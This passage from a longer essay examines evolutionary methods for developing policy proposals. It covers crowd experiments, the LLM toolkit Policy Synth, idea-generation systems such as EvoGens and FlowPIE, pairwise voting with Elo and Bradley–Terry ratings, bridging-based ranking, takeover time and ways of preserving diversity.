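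Tanaka and colleagues draw other advice from research on how people combine concepts. It helps to concentrate on shared attributes when two ideas are related, and to describe both more abstractly first when they are dissimilar. Described abstractly, the well cap keeps more oil out of the water and the payments speed up its removal, so one can at least sensibly ask how to divide the money between them. They also propose asking one crowd to judge how similar the ideas are, so that the next crowd can combine dissimilar pairs.

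### Answering a criticism instead

People can also change a proposal by revising it in response to a criticism, without combining it with another proposal. Tanaka and colleagues compared revision with combination on a real policy question, how to reduce the harm that Internet misinformation does to users. Their participants were 127 students at Kyoto University, in four crowds.

The first crowd, of 10 students, wrote 30 ideas by filling in a template with a measure, an example and an advantage. Another 10 students wrote 30 more ideas without seeing the first set, and a further 10 wrote one criticism of each of the original 30. Then 61 students wrote new ideas. About half worked from random pairs of ideas, and the others from an original idea with its criticism. Each group wrote 90. The last crowd placed all 180 new ideas on a grid with scales from 1 to 30 for novelty and practicality, and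 35 of its members finished in time.

| Rating of the new ideas | From two ideas | From an idea and a criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | 15.38 | 14.94 |
| Average practicality | 14.87 | 14.07 |
| Highest novelty | 20.71 | 23.46 |
| Highest practicality | 21.54 | 22.40 |
| Lowest novelty | 9.00 | 8.03 |
| Lowest practicality | 5.14 | 1.77 |

Ideas that combined two others were rated higher on average than ideas that answered a criticism, by less than one point on each scale. Combining also had more source material, 60 original ideas rather than 30. But when Tanaka and colleagues compared the five highest-rated ideas from each method, those that answered a criticism were rated higher for both novelty and practicality. The top ten and top twenty did not differ significantly.

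One of their examples shows how a criticism can help. A student had proposed checking information from the Internet against books, papers or interviews. The critic replied that this gives up the Internet's main advantage, easy access to information. The revised idea was to put reliable books and papers on the Internet, which keeps the original purpose and removes the objection. It's hard to see how a second, randomly chosen idea would have led there.

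Revision doesn't always go so well. The most novel of all 180 ideas began as a proposal to outsource an "Internet police" to companies. The critic asked who would know enough to tell right from wrong information, and how anyone could inspect so many websites. In the revised version, manufacturers build the Internet police into every computer, and it has expert knowledge of every field. In 2011 this simply assumed the objection away, and the raters gave the idea 6.83 for practicality. More novel ideas tended to be less practical (correlation −0.47), so a search that selects for novelty alone would collect impractical ideas like this one.

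The best new proposals matter more than the average in an evolutionary search, because selection will drop most of the others anyway. A method with a slightly lower average and a wider spread could therefore be better, and the table shows a wider spread for criticism at both ends.

I would not build a system on the top-five result alone, because it rests on very few ideas. The statistical test treats the 35 raters as the sample, so it supports the claim that other raters would prefer the same ideas, but not that another set of criticisms would produce five equally good ones. The raters had 40 minutes for 179 ideas, or about 13 seconds each, which is little time to judge whether a policy is practical. Nobody rated the 30 original ideas, so the experiment can't show whether either method improved on them.

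Tanaka and colleagues suggest having one crowd combine ideas, the next find problems with them, and the next solve those problems, and so on until problems become hard to find. In evolutionary search terms, this is crossover followed by mutation intended to fix the problems found.

### Policy Synth step by step

Language models make it possible to run such a loop without hiring a crowd for every generation. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence* (Biarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch, 2024) describes Policy Synth, an open-source toolkit that does this for policy ideas. The toolkit grew out of Smarter Crowdsourcing, a method in which experts meet in online sessions to propose solutions to a public problem. In past projects, turning the experts' suggestions into final recommendations took another three to six months.

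First, somebody writes a problem statement, usually a short paragraph. A language model turns it into search queries about the causes of the problem, and the software ranks the queries and runs the search on Google or Bing. In the 2024 version, the cheaper GPT-3.5 scanned most of the web pages and GPT-4 read the most important ones. From this material the models extract and rank sub-problems, along with the groups each one affects. In a test on the declining effectiveness of liberal democracies, the sub-problems included corruption, disinformation and political polarisation.

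A second round of searches looks for existing solutions to each sub-problem. The software removes duplicates and ideas that aren't viable, and the remaining solutions form the first population. The starting solutions thus come from the web, whereas in RHEA they came from invited experts. Biarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this can reproduce the biases of the existing literature.

A model then lists the pros and cons of each solution. Next, solutions compete in pairs, with a person or a language model voting on each pair. The published prompt for a model voter contains the sub-problem and two solutions, each with its top pro and top con. The model must choose which is "more important and practical" by answering "One", "Two" or "Neither". An Elo rating turns the votes into a fitness score.

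In crossover, a model merges several solutions into one. The software then tests how well the new version fits the problem and adopts or rejects it. Mutation rewrites a single solution. Biarnason and colleagues show results after 5, 15 and 30 generations. In a final stage, the toolkit develops the solutions into policy proposals and searches the web for evidence on them in 22 categories, such as case studies, ethical considerations and public opinion.

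### One mutation and one vote

The mutation prompt specifies a "high mutation rate" and lets the model add, modify or remove attributes as long as the result is meaningful and viable. Under a list of overriding instructions, the model must never propose frameworks or holistic approaches, each solution may contain only one core idea, and the text should aim to convince politicians and governments to act. The model must return a title, a description, the main benefit and the main obstacle.

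In the published example, the sub-problem is corruption. The parent proposes digital transparency reforms that protect media and internet freedom, open up government data, and encourage citizens to use the data to hold public servants to account. The mutated proposal is a whistleblower programme with legal protection against retaliation, options for anonymity, and rewards.

This may well be a good idea, but it has very little in common with its parent. It keeps the goal of exposing corruption but drops open data, internet freedom and monitoring by citizens. A typical mutation in the road-safety example switched one of six bits, whereas here the model has replaced nearly the whole proposal. Selection can accumulate improvements only if children resemble their parents. If they don't, the parent's high rating is weak evidence that the child is good, and the search becomes an inefficient way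 of asking a model for new ideas.

The mutation also doesn't answer a criticism the way the Kyoto students did. The prompt includes the parent's main obstacle, resistance from public servants and a lack of technical expertise. The child doesn't overcome this obstacle but has a different one, political resistance and the cost of running the programme. The published prompts use the list of pros and cons in the vote, where it helps decide which solutions survive. A designer who believes the top-five result from Kyoto could try adding the strongest con to the mutation prompt as well, with an instruction to solve it and leave everything else unchanged.

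The published vote is awkward for a different reason. One solution is participatory budgeting, in which local citizens decide how to spend part of the public budget. The other bundles civic education, the modernisation of institutions and digital tools into one programme for revitalising democracy. The bundle wins. But the mutation prompt expressly forbids holistic approaches and asks for one core idea, so the voter has just rewarded the kind of solution that the mutation step has orders to avoid. (The two prompts come from differently configured runs, one for philanthropies and one for civil society working with governments, so they may never have worked against each other in the same search.)

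### Where people come in

Users can change the instructions for every stage, for example to favour solutions that a ministry can implement quickly. They can also edit the outputs and deactivate a sub-problem outside their mandate so that later steps ignore it. People can do the pairwise voting themselves on All Our Ideas, a website for public pairwise surveys.

All of these interventions are optional. Biarnason and colleagues also ran fully automated tests for 5 to 20 days, in which people only wrote the problem statement. Whether people act as judges in Policy Synth therefore depends on how an institution uses it. Large runs cost from a few thousand to tens of thousands of dollars in 2024, after the price had fallen by about 75% since June 2023.

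The current version keeps the same design. The Citizens Foundation, the non-profit behind the toolkit, says that agents run over a thousand search queries per problem and breed solutions over many generations, and that every idea has an Elo rating, researched pros and cons, and a family tree. Users can run the same analysis on GPT, Claude and Gemini and compare the results. The toolkit is available as a programming library and a visual workflow editor inside Your Priorities, the foundation's platform for online participation. People now review all outputs in spreadsheets, voting rounds or workshops.

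Some of the listed projects are close to the original purpose. In one, more than 2,200 workers ranked 96 concerns about generative AI, and Policy Synth developed policy solutions for the top 20. Others use only the document-reading parts. One of these compared Icelandic law with EU directives and found 52 unjustified additions in a pilot on telecoms. These examples don't test whether the evolution improves anything. The 2024 comparison with experts' recommendations doesn't either, because it examined solutions after 15 generations but didn't compare the seeds in the same way.

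### Distant parents

Tests of the individual operators are found only in work on systems that generate research ideas. Researchers can remove one operator at a time from these systems and compare the results, which is called an ablation.

*EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the alignment problem with a template that gives every idea a title, a motivation, a description, a method and a rationale. A language model scores the ideas on six qualities, of which innovativeness counts most, and the scores determine how each idea is mutated. The top two fifths get conservative changes based on closely related papers, the next two fifths get changes that draw on neighbouring topics, and the bottom fifth get radical changes based on distant literature. This is a sensible use of the ranking because a big change can do more harm to a good idea.

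For crossover, the system converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and sorts the ideas into clusters. It takes the best idea from each cluster and pairs it with the most distant one still available. Tanaka and colleagues had proposed a similar method for crowds. The system then prompts the model to break both parent ideas into components such as assumption, method and scope, look for conflicts, and recombine components instead of phrases. If the parents are too far apart, the model uses the first as a base and adds exactly one mechanism from the second. It must also state what each parent contributed.

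Li and colleagues report the following shares of ideas that pass a threshold for each quality:

| Version | Novelty | Diversity | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Random pairing | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| No crossover | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Same mutation for all ideas | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Same mutation, no crossover | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The largest effect is on novelty, which falls from 0.40 to 0.06 without the different kinds of mutation. Crossover adds 0.15 to novelty with those mutations, but almost nothing without them. Pairing distant parents doesn't affect novelty. It may slightly improve diversity and quality, but the version with random pairing also chose its parents by a different method, so the improvement may not be due to the distance between parents.

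The measures also somewhat favor this kind of system. An idea counts as novel if a text-comparison program scores it as different enough from the papers the system started with. Radical mutation deliberately brings in distant literature, so it will raise measured novelty whether or not the idea makes sense. Another language model judges quality by comparing ideas in pairs in a tournament. No person rated anything, and Li and colleagues didn't measure how much the results vary between runs, so differences of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily be chance.

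### Outside material

*FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings in outside material at the mutation step. The system first builds a network of 16,050 recent patents, linking those that cite each other, share technical features or have similar content. It explores this network to write its initial ideas. During crossover, a language model recombines the core technical features of two parents. Some of the offspring then mutate. The program picks patents from a part of the network that has no connection to the idea's own neighbourhood, and the model tries to work them into the idea. A policy version might try to work material on hospital hygiene or aviation into a proposal on road safety.

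A language model scores each idea's fitness by rating its novelty and feasibility. On topics in AI research, the average score rises from 0.68 for the initial ideas to 0.76 after evolution. Without the outside material, it reaches 0.73 and the ideas are less diverse. By the system's own scoring, then, outside material accounts for a bit over a third of the gain. When Wang and colleagues started the evolution from ideas by two other systems, the scores rose by 0.02 and 0.05, and accuracy and similarity scores on a separate benchmark rose by only 0.3% to 2.5%.

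Unlike EvoGens, FlowPIE was evaluated by human judges. Doctoral students in computer science rated a sample of ideas without knowing which system had produced them. FlowPIE had the highest average, 0.39 against 0.34 for the runner-up, and the two were about level on feasibility (0.36 against 0.37). But the students rated only finished ideas from complete systems, not the initial population or the version without outside material, so their ratings can't show that crossover or mutation helped.

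Part of the gain may exist only in the fitness score. On biomedical topics, the score rose with evolution in every field. But when Wang and colleagues had a different model rank the ideas against those in published papers, novelty rose from 0.750 to 0.825 while feasibility fell from 0.136 to 0.105. The Kyoto raters saw the same trade-off between novelty and practicality, and here the search moved toward novelty.

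Both systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write the ideas. Stronger models would probably merge two texts better, but it is unclear whether that would make the choice of parents more or less important. It is also uncertain how much of this applies to policy, because a research idea that borrows a method from a distant field can fail in a laboratory with little harm, while a borrowed policy needs a budget, a legal basis and somebody to run it.

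### How combined texts go wrong

A common complaint about combined texts is that they just list the measures of both parents. Li and colleagues tell their model to avoid "simple concatenation", and the Policy Synth rule about one core idea guards against the same problem. Either the rule doesn't always work or not every run included it. One Policy Synth solution to election violence proposes a training programme for community groups, civil society organisations and political parties, along with a mobile alert system for reporting threats. The text presents "the integration of these two components" as a strength, but nothing in it makes either depend on the other.

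Listing every measure from both parents sometimes gives the best child. In the road-safety example, the best child of 110000 and 001100 was 111100, which contains everything from both parents, but the score subtracted the cost of each measure. A judge who only has to say which of two texts is more important and practical doesn't subtract anything for extra measures, so a bundle gets credit for all its benefits and the search ends up producing bundles. To prevent this, either the score has to include a cost for each measure, or the rules have to limit how many measures a proposal may contain.

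Combining two proposals that each make sense can produce one that contradicts itself. Suppose one road-safety proposal funds speed cameras from the fines they bring in, and another replaces fines with compulsory driving courses. A child that combines the cameras with the courses reads well but has no funding for the cameras. The whistleblower programme has a milder version of this problem, although it came from mutation. It offers both anonymity and a reward, but somebody has to know whom to pay. A lawyer could handle the payment, for instance, but the proposal doesn't mention any such arrangement. A quick reader will see two attractive features and miss the conflict between them. The EvoGens prompt includes an instruction to check for conflicts before combining anything, which is the right time, but a separate model or person looking only for contradictions would be a stronger safeguard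 than the model that wrote the text.

Detail gets lost because each new proposal is a rewrite. A model that summarises two parents tends to keep the general purpose and drop the exceptions, figures and conditions, which are often what the negotiations were about. In the Policy Synth mutation, the protection of media freedom disappeared without comment. Small losses add up over generations. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping a given safeguard (an invented figure), the safeguard would have a 46% chance of surviving 15 generations and a 21% chance of surviving 30. Biarnason and colleagues report that when a model shortens source documents, about 10% of its outputs contain errors, and they use three other models to check each output for correctness, completeness and invented content. The same checks would suit offspring, with the parents as the source documents. A simpler protection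 is to mark certain clauses as fixed, so that the program copies them word for word and the model can't change them.

Proposals also tend to get longer, because adding a sentence is easier than deciding which one to delete. The description of the transparency reforms grew from 40 words to 82 after mutation, and in the published vote, the winning bundle is more than twice as long as participatory budgeting. Two examples don't establish a trend, and neither Biarnason and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how often any of these faults occur. But if judges prefer longer texts even slightly, selection will favour them in every generation, and each comparison will take longer to read. A word limit stops this growth but causes more detail to be lost, so it works best when the fixed clauses don't count towards it.

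## From pairwise comparisons to a ranking

RHEA took its fitness scores from an outcome predictor, and EvoGens and FlowPIE took theirs from language models. When people are the judges, the simplest method is to ask each person to rate proposals out of five. Policy Synth instead uses votes between pairs of proposals.

### Why ask for a comparison

Raters use the same scale differently. One gives a 4 to any sensible proposal, while another saves it for exceptional ones, so a weak proposal can get a high average because generous raters happened to see it. Standards also drift, and after twenty good proposals a rater may give a 3 to one that would have got a 4 at the start. This is a problem in an evolutionary search, where proposals are supposed to improve, because the marks may not reflect the improvement. Raters who compare two proposals don't need a scale, since they only choose the better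 one.

*Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) adds some practical reasons for comparing ideas in pairs. A person who has to choose can't call every idea excellent, which is useful when there isn't money for everything. The program picks the pairs, so anyone who wants to push one idea up must vote many times before it appears, which makes manipulation harder but not impossible. People also find the task reasonably enjoyable. According to Biarnason and colleagues, language models, like people, do better with two items at a time than with a long list.

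The drawback is that a comparison records only a relative preference. If a voter thinks both proposals are terrible and picks the less terrible one, the vote looks like any other, so a search could produce a clear winner that most voters would rather not adopt. One simple precaution is to enter "change nothing" as a proposal. Voters as a group consider anything that ranks below it worse than the status quo.

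The practical case for pairwise comparisons is stronger than the experimental evidence for them. Salganik and Levy leave basic checks to future work, including whether people give the same answer when they see the same pair twice.

### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Elo ratings come from chess. Every proposal starts with the same rating R, say 1500. Before a vote between A and B, the program calculates A's expected score, which is its probability of winning according to the current ratings:

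E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

After the vote, it updates A's rating:

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (S − E(A))

S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. The constant K sets how far one vote can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If A is rated 1500, B is rated 1600 and K = 32, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(100/400)) = 1/2.78, or about 0.36. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, which is the more likely result under these ratings, B gains only about 12 points and A loses 12.

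The program can make this update after every vote without going back to earlier ones, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If A and B both start at 1500, A wins the first vote and B wins the second, B finishes about 3 points ahead, although each has won once. Giving later results more weight makes sense in chess, where players get better or worse and recent games are better evidence of their current strength, but the text of a proposal stays the same, so the order of its votes carries no information.

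The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by using all the votes at once. It gives each proposal a strength p, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

The program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. If p = 10^(R/400), the formula for the probability of winning a comparison is the same as Elo's expected score, so the two methods use the same model of how people vote but estimate it differently.

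Say A has won three of its four votes against B, and B three of its four against C. With no other votes, A's estimated strength is three times B's and nine times C's, so the model gives A a 90% chance of beating C, although nobody has compared them. Inferring results this way makes it possible to rank many proposals from few votes, but it rests on the strong assumption that all voters judge by one common scale and differ only by chance.

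If a proposal has won every vote, its best-fitting strength is infinite. This will happen fairly often when proposals have few votes. For example, a proposal that wins 80% of its votes in the long run has an 11% chance of winning its first ten. The usual solution is to add a mild prior that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

### Counting the votes

A population of 200 proposals makes 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, far too many for people to judge in every generation. If each proposal takes part in ten comparisons, the search needs 1,000 votes per generation, because each vote covers two proposals, and 15,000 votes over 15 generations.

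A full ranking of 200 proposals can't be guaranteed with 1,000 answers, even from a perfectly consistent judge. It takes at least 1,246, because each answer can at best halve the number of orders that are still possible. An evolutionary search can work with fewer, since it only requires a rough idea of which proposals to keep and combine. It can even work without ratings. In tournament selection with pairs, a person can pick the winner of each pair directly, so choosing 200 parents takes 200 votes, or 3,000 over 15 generations. However, each choice then depends on one person's opinion.

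The reading time depends on the length of the proposals. At 240 words a minute, a pair of 80-word descriptions takes 40 seconds to read, so 15,000 votes require 167 hours of reading. With one-page proposals of 400 words, the total is over 800 hours. Neither figure includes time to think about the proposals.

Takagi's limit of 10 or 20 generations applied to a single judge. Bao, Sakamoto and Nickerson (2011), in *Evaluating Design Solutions Using Crowds*, argue that a crowd greatly reduces the fatigue problem because tired people can leave and others can take over. They are probably right, but the people who don't get tired then supply most of the votes. In two public surveys that Salganik and Levy analysed, keeping only each person's first ten answers, and dropping everyone who gave fewer than ten, would have discarded about three quarters of the answers.

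A program can also need fewer votes if it chooses pairs well. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a vote is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the first proposal wins. This product is 0.25 for an even contest but 0.09 when one proposal has a 90% chance of winning, so a vote on the second pair gives about a third as much information. It therefore helps to pair proposals with similar ratings. It also helps to concentrate votes on proposals near the cutoff for survival.

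Salganik and Levy warn that the most informative pairs may not be the ones people enjoy answering. Suppose close contests double the information in each vote, but people quit after 8 votes instead of 20. Each person then contributes a fifth less information in total. This worry is plausible because close contests are also likely to be the hardest to decide.

### Surveys that grow

Salganik and Levy created the website All Our Ideas to run what they call pairwise wiki surveys. Policy Synth can use the site to collect human votes. Visitors vote on pairs of ideas for as long as they like, and can add their own for later visitors to vote on. In evolutionary terms, people supply and judge the population, but nobody recombines the ideas.

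New York's Mayor's Office used the website from October 2010 to January 2011 to survey people for the city's sustainability plan. The survey started with 25 ideas. The 1,436 respondents gave 31,893 answers, about 22 each, and submitted 464 ideas, of which the office accepted 244. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a similar survey on education with 60 starting ideas and 1,668 respondents. Respondents wrote 8 of the 10 highest-scoring ideas in New York and 7 of the 10 in the OECD survey.

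The respondents' ideas scored lower on average than the starting ideas, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so they included most of the best ideas and some of the worst. The ideas from the Kyoto students who answered a criticism also had a wider spread, but a search can only benefit from that if there are enough votes to sort the ideas.

New York's 269 active ideas made 36,046 possible pairs, more than the number of answers, so some pairs were never compared. Salganik and Levy therefore estimated how much each respondent values each idea, using a model similar to Bradley–Terry and drawing on other people's answers where a respondent gave few. An idea's score, from 0 to 100, is the estimated chance that a random respondent would prefer it to another random idea. Because the score averages across respondents, someone who votes 500 times counts as one person, whereas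 with plain Elo ratings that person has as much influence as 500 people who vote once.

An official in the Mayor's Office said that one popular suggestion, connecting ships in port to the electricity grid, involved both energy and freight, which the office treated as separate areas. The top idea was to protect the city's drinking water by banning fracking in its watershed. The office already wanted to protect the watershed but would have said so in more general terms, so the votes partly measured the wording.

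### Marks or votes for a winner

An experiment by Bao and colleagues shows how much the form of the question affects selection, although it compared two ways of judging ideas one at a time, not in pairs. They drew 180 ideas at random from the oil-spill solutions written by crowds and experts. In one method, people rated an idea's originality or practicality on a five-point scale. In the other, called prediction voting, people heard that one of the 180 ideas had won an award and had to say whether the idea they were judging was the winner. Ten people judged each idea by each method.

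| | Five-point rating | Prediction voting |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 101 |
| Average time per judgment | 21 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Result for most ideas | Near the middle of the scale | Two votes or fewer |
| Distinct levels of quality | 47 | About 5 |

The voting and rating results correlated moderately (0.46 for originality and 0.51 for practicality). Without the 84 ideas that got no votes, the correlations rose to about 0.8. People in the voting group made six more judgments each on average, and the rating task took 26 hours longer to complete. Bao and colleagues suggest that rating may be less fun.

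They then simulated 10,000 tournaments between two ideas with each set of scores, redrawing whenever the two were tied. With ratings, weak ideas sometimes became parents. With votes, an idea that nobody had picked could never win, so about half the ideas had no chance of becoming parents.

Bao and colleagues recommend prediction voting for early generations, when many ideas are poor, and ratings for later ones, when most are good. I'm less sure about using prediction voting early, because an idea that one person in ten would pick as the winner still has a 35% chance of getting no votes from ten people. Early on, a poor proposal is also more likely to contain a measure that a better one needs, like measures 3, 4 and 5 in the three-expert example. Prediction voting seems better suited to picking a shortlist at the end, when nobody needs the rest as parents.

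### What one ranking hides

Consider three road-safety proposals, a lower speed limit (L), cameras (C) and a night bus (N), and three voters with these preferences:

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | C | N |
| 2 | C | N | L |
| 3 | N | L | C |

L beats C, C beats N, and N beats L, each by two votes to one. Whichever proposal the group adopts, a majority would rather have one of the others. This is a majority cycle, and no ranking can represent it. Each proposal has won three of its six votes, so Bradley–Terry gives them equal strength and predicts even odds in every contest. Elo puts them in an order that depends on which votes came last.

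In an evolutionary search, a cycle can look like progress. N replaces L as the dominant proposal, C replaces N, and then L replaces C, each time with the support of two thirds of the voters. Checking each voter for consistency won't reveal the cycle, because all three voters here are consistent. Comparing vote shares with the model's predictions could reveal it, but that requires many votes on the same pairs. With 1,000 votes and 19,900 pairs, at most about one pair in twenty gets any votes.

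Permanent minorities cause a different problem. Say 60% of voters prefer any road measure to any bus measure, and the other 40% prefer the reverse. Every contest between the two kinds goes 60 to 40, which in the Bradley–Terry model is a gap of about 70 rating points. Suppose half the proposals are about buses, all proposals of the same kind are equally good, and only the top half survives. Accurate ratings then remove every bus proposal in one generation. Afterwards, 40% of voters can only choose between proposals they don't want, and their later votes still count as support for whichever one they pick.

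The outcome also depends on who votes and how often. Suppose 60 people prefer A and vote twice each, while 40 prefer B and vote five times each. B then wins by 200 votes to 120. Salganik and Levy's scoring corrects for this because it counts people rather than votes, but it can't correct for people who never took part. New York publicised its survey at community meetings and on social media, and Salganik and Levy say its respondents are not a random sample of any larger population. They recommend combining such surveys with proper sampling.

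### Ranking by the least supportive group

Bridging-based ranking favours proposals with support across groups that usually disagree. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, use a simple version in which a proposal's score is the lowest level of agreement in any group:

b = min(a₁, a₂, ..., a_N)

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees with the proposal, a₂ the share of the second, and so on. If 90% of one group and 30% of another agree, the score is 30%. A second proposal with 65% and 60% agreement scores 60% and ranks higher. This is true even if the first group is four times as large as the other, in which case overall support is 78% for the first proposal and 64% for the second.

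Konya and colleagues used this score to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. In each of three runs, 250 to 300 Americans answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so a model estimated the missing votes. GPT-4 then turned the answers with the highest bridging scores into 30 to 40 policy clauses, and the organisers chose 7 to 15 of them. Experts revised the draft, a second group of Americans commented on it, and about 1,000 more voted on the final version. Each run took two weeks and cost about $10,000.

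| Guidelines | Overall support | Support in the least supportive group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% |

These results are good, given that one of the subjects is divisive. At least 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported each set of guidelines. But all three runs used bridging, so they can't show whether ranking by overall support would have done worse. Voters also had no alternative to compare with each set, and some clauses are hard to oppose. For example, 94% supported a vaccine clause under which the assistant should always suggest consulting a medical professional. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose platform ran the dialogues.

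The lowest of many figures also depends partly on chance. Konya and colleagues divided the final voters in six ways, such as by age and by party, which gave 19 overlapping groups of at least 100 people. Even if true support were 75% in every group, measured support in a group of 100 would often be about four points too high or too low. Some of the gap between the two columns may therefore be due to chance rather than real disagreement.

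Bridging only helps with divisions that the groups capture. If the drivers and bus users from the earlier example are spread evenly over ages, religions and parties, every demographic group is split 60 to 40, so a road proposal has a bridging score of 60% and the bus users still lose. Konya and colleagues mention forming groups from how people vote instead, as the opinion-mapping platform Polis does. This should identify the bus users as a group if there are enough votes on buses.

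They acknowledge two more limits. The score ignores how large each group is, and the least agreeable group decides it alone. They therefore propose a more general score, an average of the groups' agreement in which each group j has the weight

w_j = e^(α(b − a_j)) × s_j^β

where s_j is the group's share of the population. With α = 0 and β = 1, the result is ordinary overall support. As α grows, the least supportive group counts for more, until the score equals b. For the two proposals above, with β = 1, the first leads by 78% to 64% when α is 0, but with α at 2 the second is just ahead, by 64% to 63%. Choosing α means deciding how much a minority's objection counts, and Konya and colleagues treat it as an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

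Their method asks people whether they agree with an answer. To use bridging with pairwise votes, the program could fit a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each group and score each proposal by its lowest rating. With three groups, it would need about 3,000 votes per generation to get the same ten comparisons per proposal in each group. Pairwise votes also can't distinguish a group that likes everything from one that likes nothing, so "change nothing" would have to be among the proposals here as well.

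### How fast one proposal takes over

Ranking affects variety as well as quality, because each generation contains more copies or descendants of the proposals at the top. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, measure this with the takeover time. They imagine a population in which selection only copies proposals, without any recombination or mutation, and calculate how many generations it takes until the best one fills all places but one. For tournaments of size s in a population of n, they get

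t = (ln n + ln(ln n)) / ln s

With 64 proposals and tournaments of two, this is (4.16 + 1.43) / 0.69, or about 8.06 generations.

The formula is easy to check. The winner of a tournament is something other than the best proposal only if none of the s contestants is a copy of it. If Q is the share of the population that isn't a copy of the best, the next generation's share is therefore Q^s, which for pairs is Q². It starts at 63/64 and has to fall to 1/64. Squaring it again and again gives these numbers of copies of the best proposal:

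| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected copies out of 64 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 41 | 55 | 63 |

The exact takeover time is 8.04 generations, so the approximation is very good. Tournaments of four take half as long. With 200 proposals compared in pairs, takeover takes about ten generations, well within a search of 15 generations.

Goldberg and Deb show that selection by rank behaves the same way on average if the chance of becoming a parent falls in equal steps from twice the average for the best proposal to zero for the worst. The formula therefore also applies to a search that ranks proposals by Elo and selects parents this way.

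Inconsistent judges slow the process down. If they pick the better of two proposals only three times in four, the takeover time is about 17 generations instead of 8, according to Goldberg and Deb's equation for that case. *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* models this kind of delay in more detail.

These are averages, and luck matters most at the start, when there is only one copy of the best proposal. If the program draws both contestants of all 64 tournaments at random from the whole population, the best proposal has a 13% chance of never being drawn and so disappearing. Elitism prevents this. In the same generation, about 43% of all proposals leave no copy. Luck would reduce variety even if every proposal were equally good, because some get drawn more often than others, and their copies then have more chances in the next round. Biologists call this genetic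 drift. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies how strong it is under the common selection methods.

In a real search, recombination and mutation keep adding new proposals, so the population doesn't become 64 identical texts. Goldberg and Deb treat the takeover time as a rough guide to how long a search can run before it has to rely mainly on mutation to explore. By then the parents are nearly the same, so recombining them produces little that is new. If a language model does the mutating and tends to write similar ideas, variety will return slowly.

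### Keeping different proposals alive

The simplest remedy is lower selection pressure. Goldberg and Deb see some sense in starting with low pressure and raising it later, so that the search doesn't discard useful parts before their value becomes clear. But this takes more generations, and each one requires another round of votes.

Niching makes similar proposals share their fitness. If four near-copies each score 80, each is reduced to 20, and a lone proposal that scores 50 ranks above them all. This only works if the scores have a meaningful zero. Salganik and Levy's scale from 0 to 100 has one, but Elo ratings don't. Dividing an Elo rating of 1600 by four gives 400, and the search would throw out all four copies. The program also needs a measure of similarity. It can count the differing bits in a road-safety package, but with prose it has to rely on a language model or on people, because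 two proposals can share most of their words and still differ in who pays.

Another option is to divide the population into sub-populations that occasionally exchange their best proposals. Four groups of 50 would each converge in about eight generations, slightly faster than one group of 200, but probably on different proposals. Goldberg and Deb explain that each group can then develop its own good parts, which later exchanges bring together. They don't consider this a general cure, because the exchange helps only if recombination can join the parts without breaking them. For policy proposals, each group could also have its own judges, an advantage Goldberg and Deb don't discuss. If bus users judged one group and drivers another, the bus proposals would survive long enough for somebody to combine them with the road proposals.

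A quality-diversity archive goes further by removing the single ranking. The designer chooses a few descriptive features, such as a proposal's cost and the kind of measure it relies on, and uses them to divide the possible proposals into cells. A new proposal competes only within its own cell, where the archive keeps the best one or the best few. An expensive rail scheme, however popular, can't displace a cheap rule about headlights, because the two are in different cells.

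Comparing proposals only within cells suits human judges surprisingly well. With 200 proposals spread evenly over 20 cells, each cell contains 10 proposals and 45 pairs, so 900 votes are enough to compare every proposal with all the others in its cell. That is less than the 1,000 votes needed for a rough ranking of the whole population. Several people would still have to judge each pair before the result was reliable. The archive will also keep poor proposals in cells that have no good ones, and it preserves variety only in the features the designer chose. If "who pays" isn't one of those features, all the surviving proposals might make the same people pay.

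### What happened to the music

DarwinTunes, a project at Imperial College London, evolved short loops of sound over thousands of generations with human judges (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012, *Evolution of music by public choice*). The first loops were randomly generated. According to Imperial's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection*, the population was 100 eight-second loops. Listeners rated them on a five-point scale in batches of 20. The program paired up the ten best loops in a batch and mixed their musical elements to make 20 new ones, which replaced the whole batch, including the parents.

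Inside Science reports that 6,931 listeners had given 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops by generation 2,513, or fewer than two ratings per loop. Listeners might have become more demanding during the search, which would have made ratings from different stages hard to compare. MacCallum and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which listeners rated loops from different generations without being told which generation each came from. The loops' appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations, then stayed about level for roughly the last three quarters of the search.

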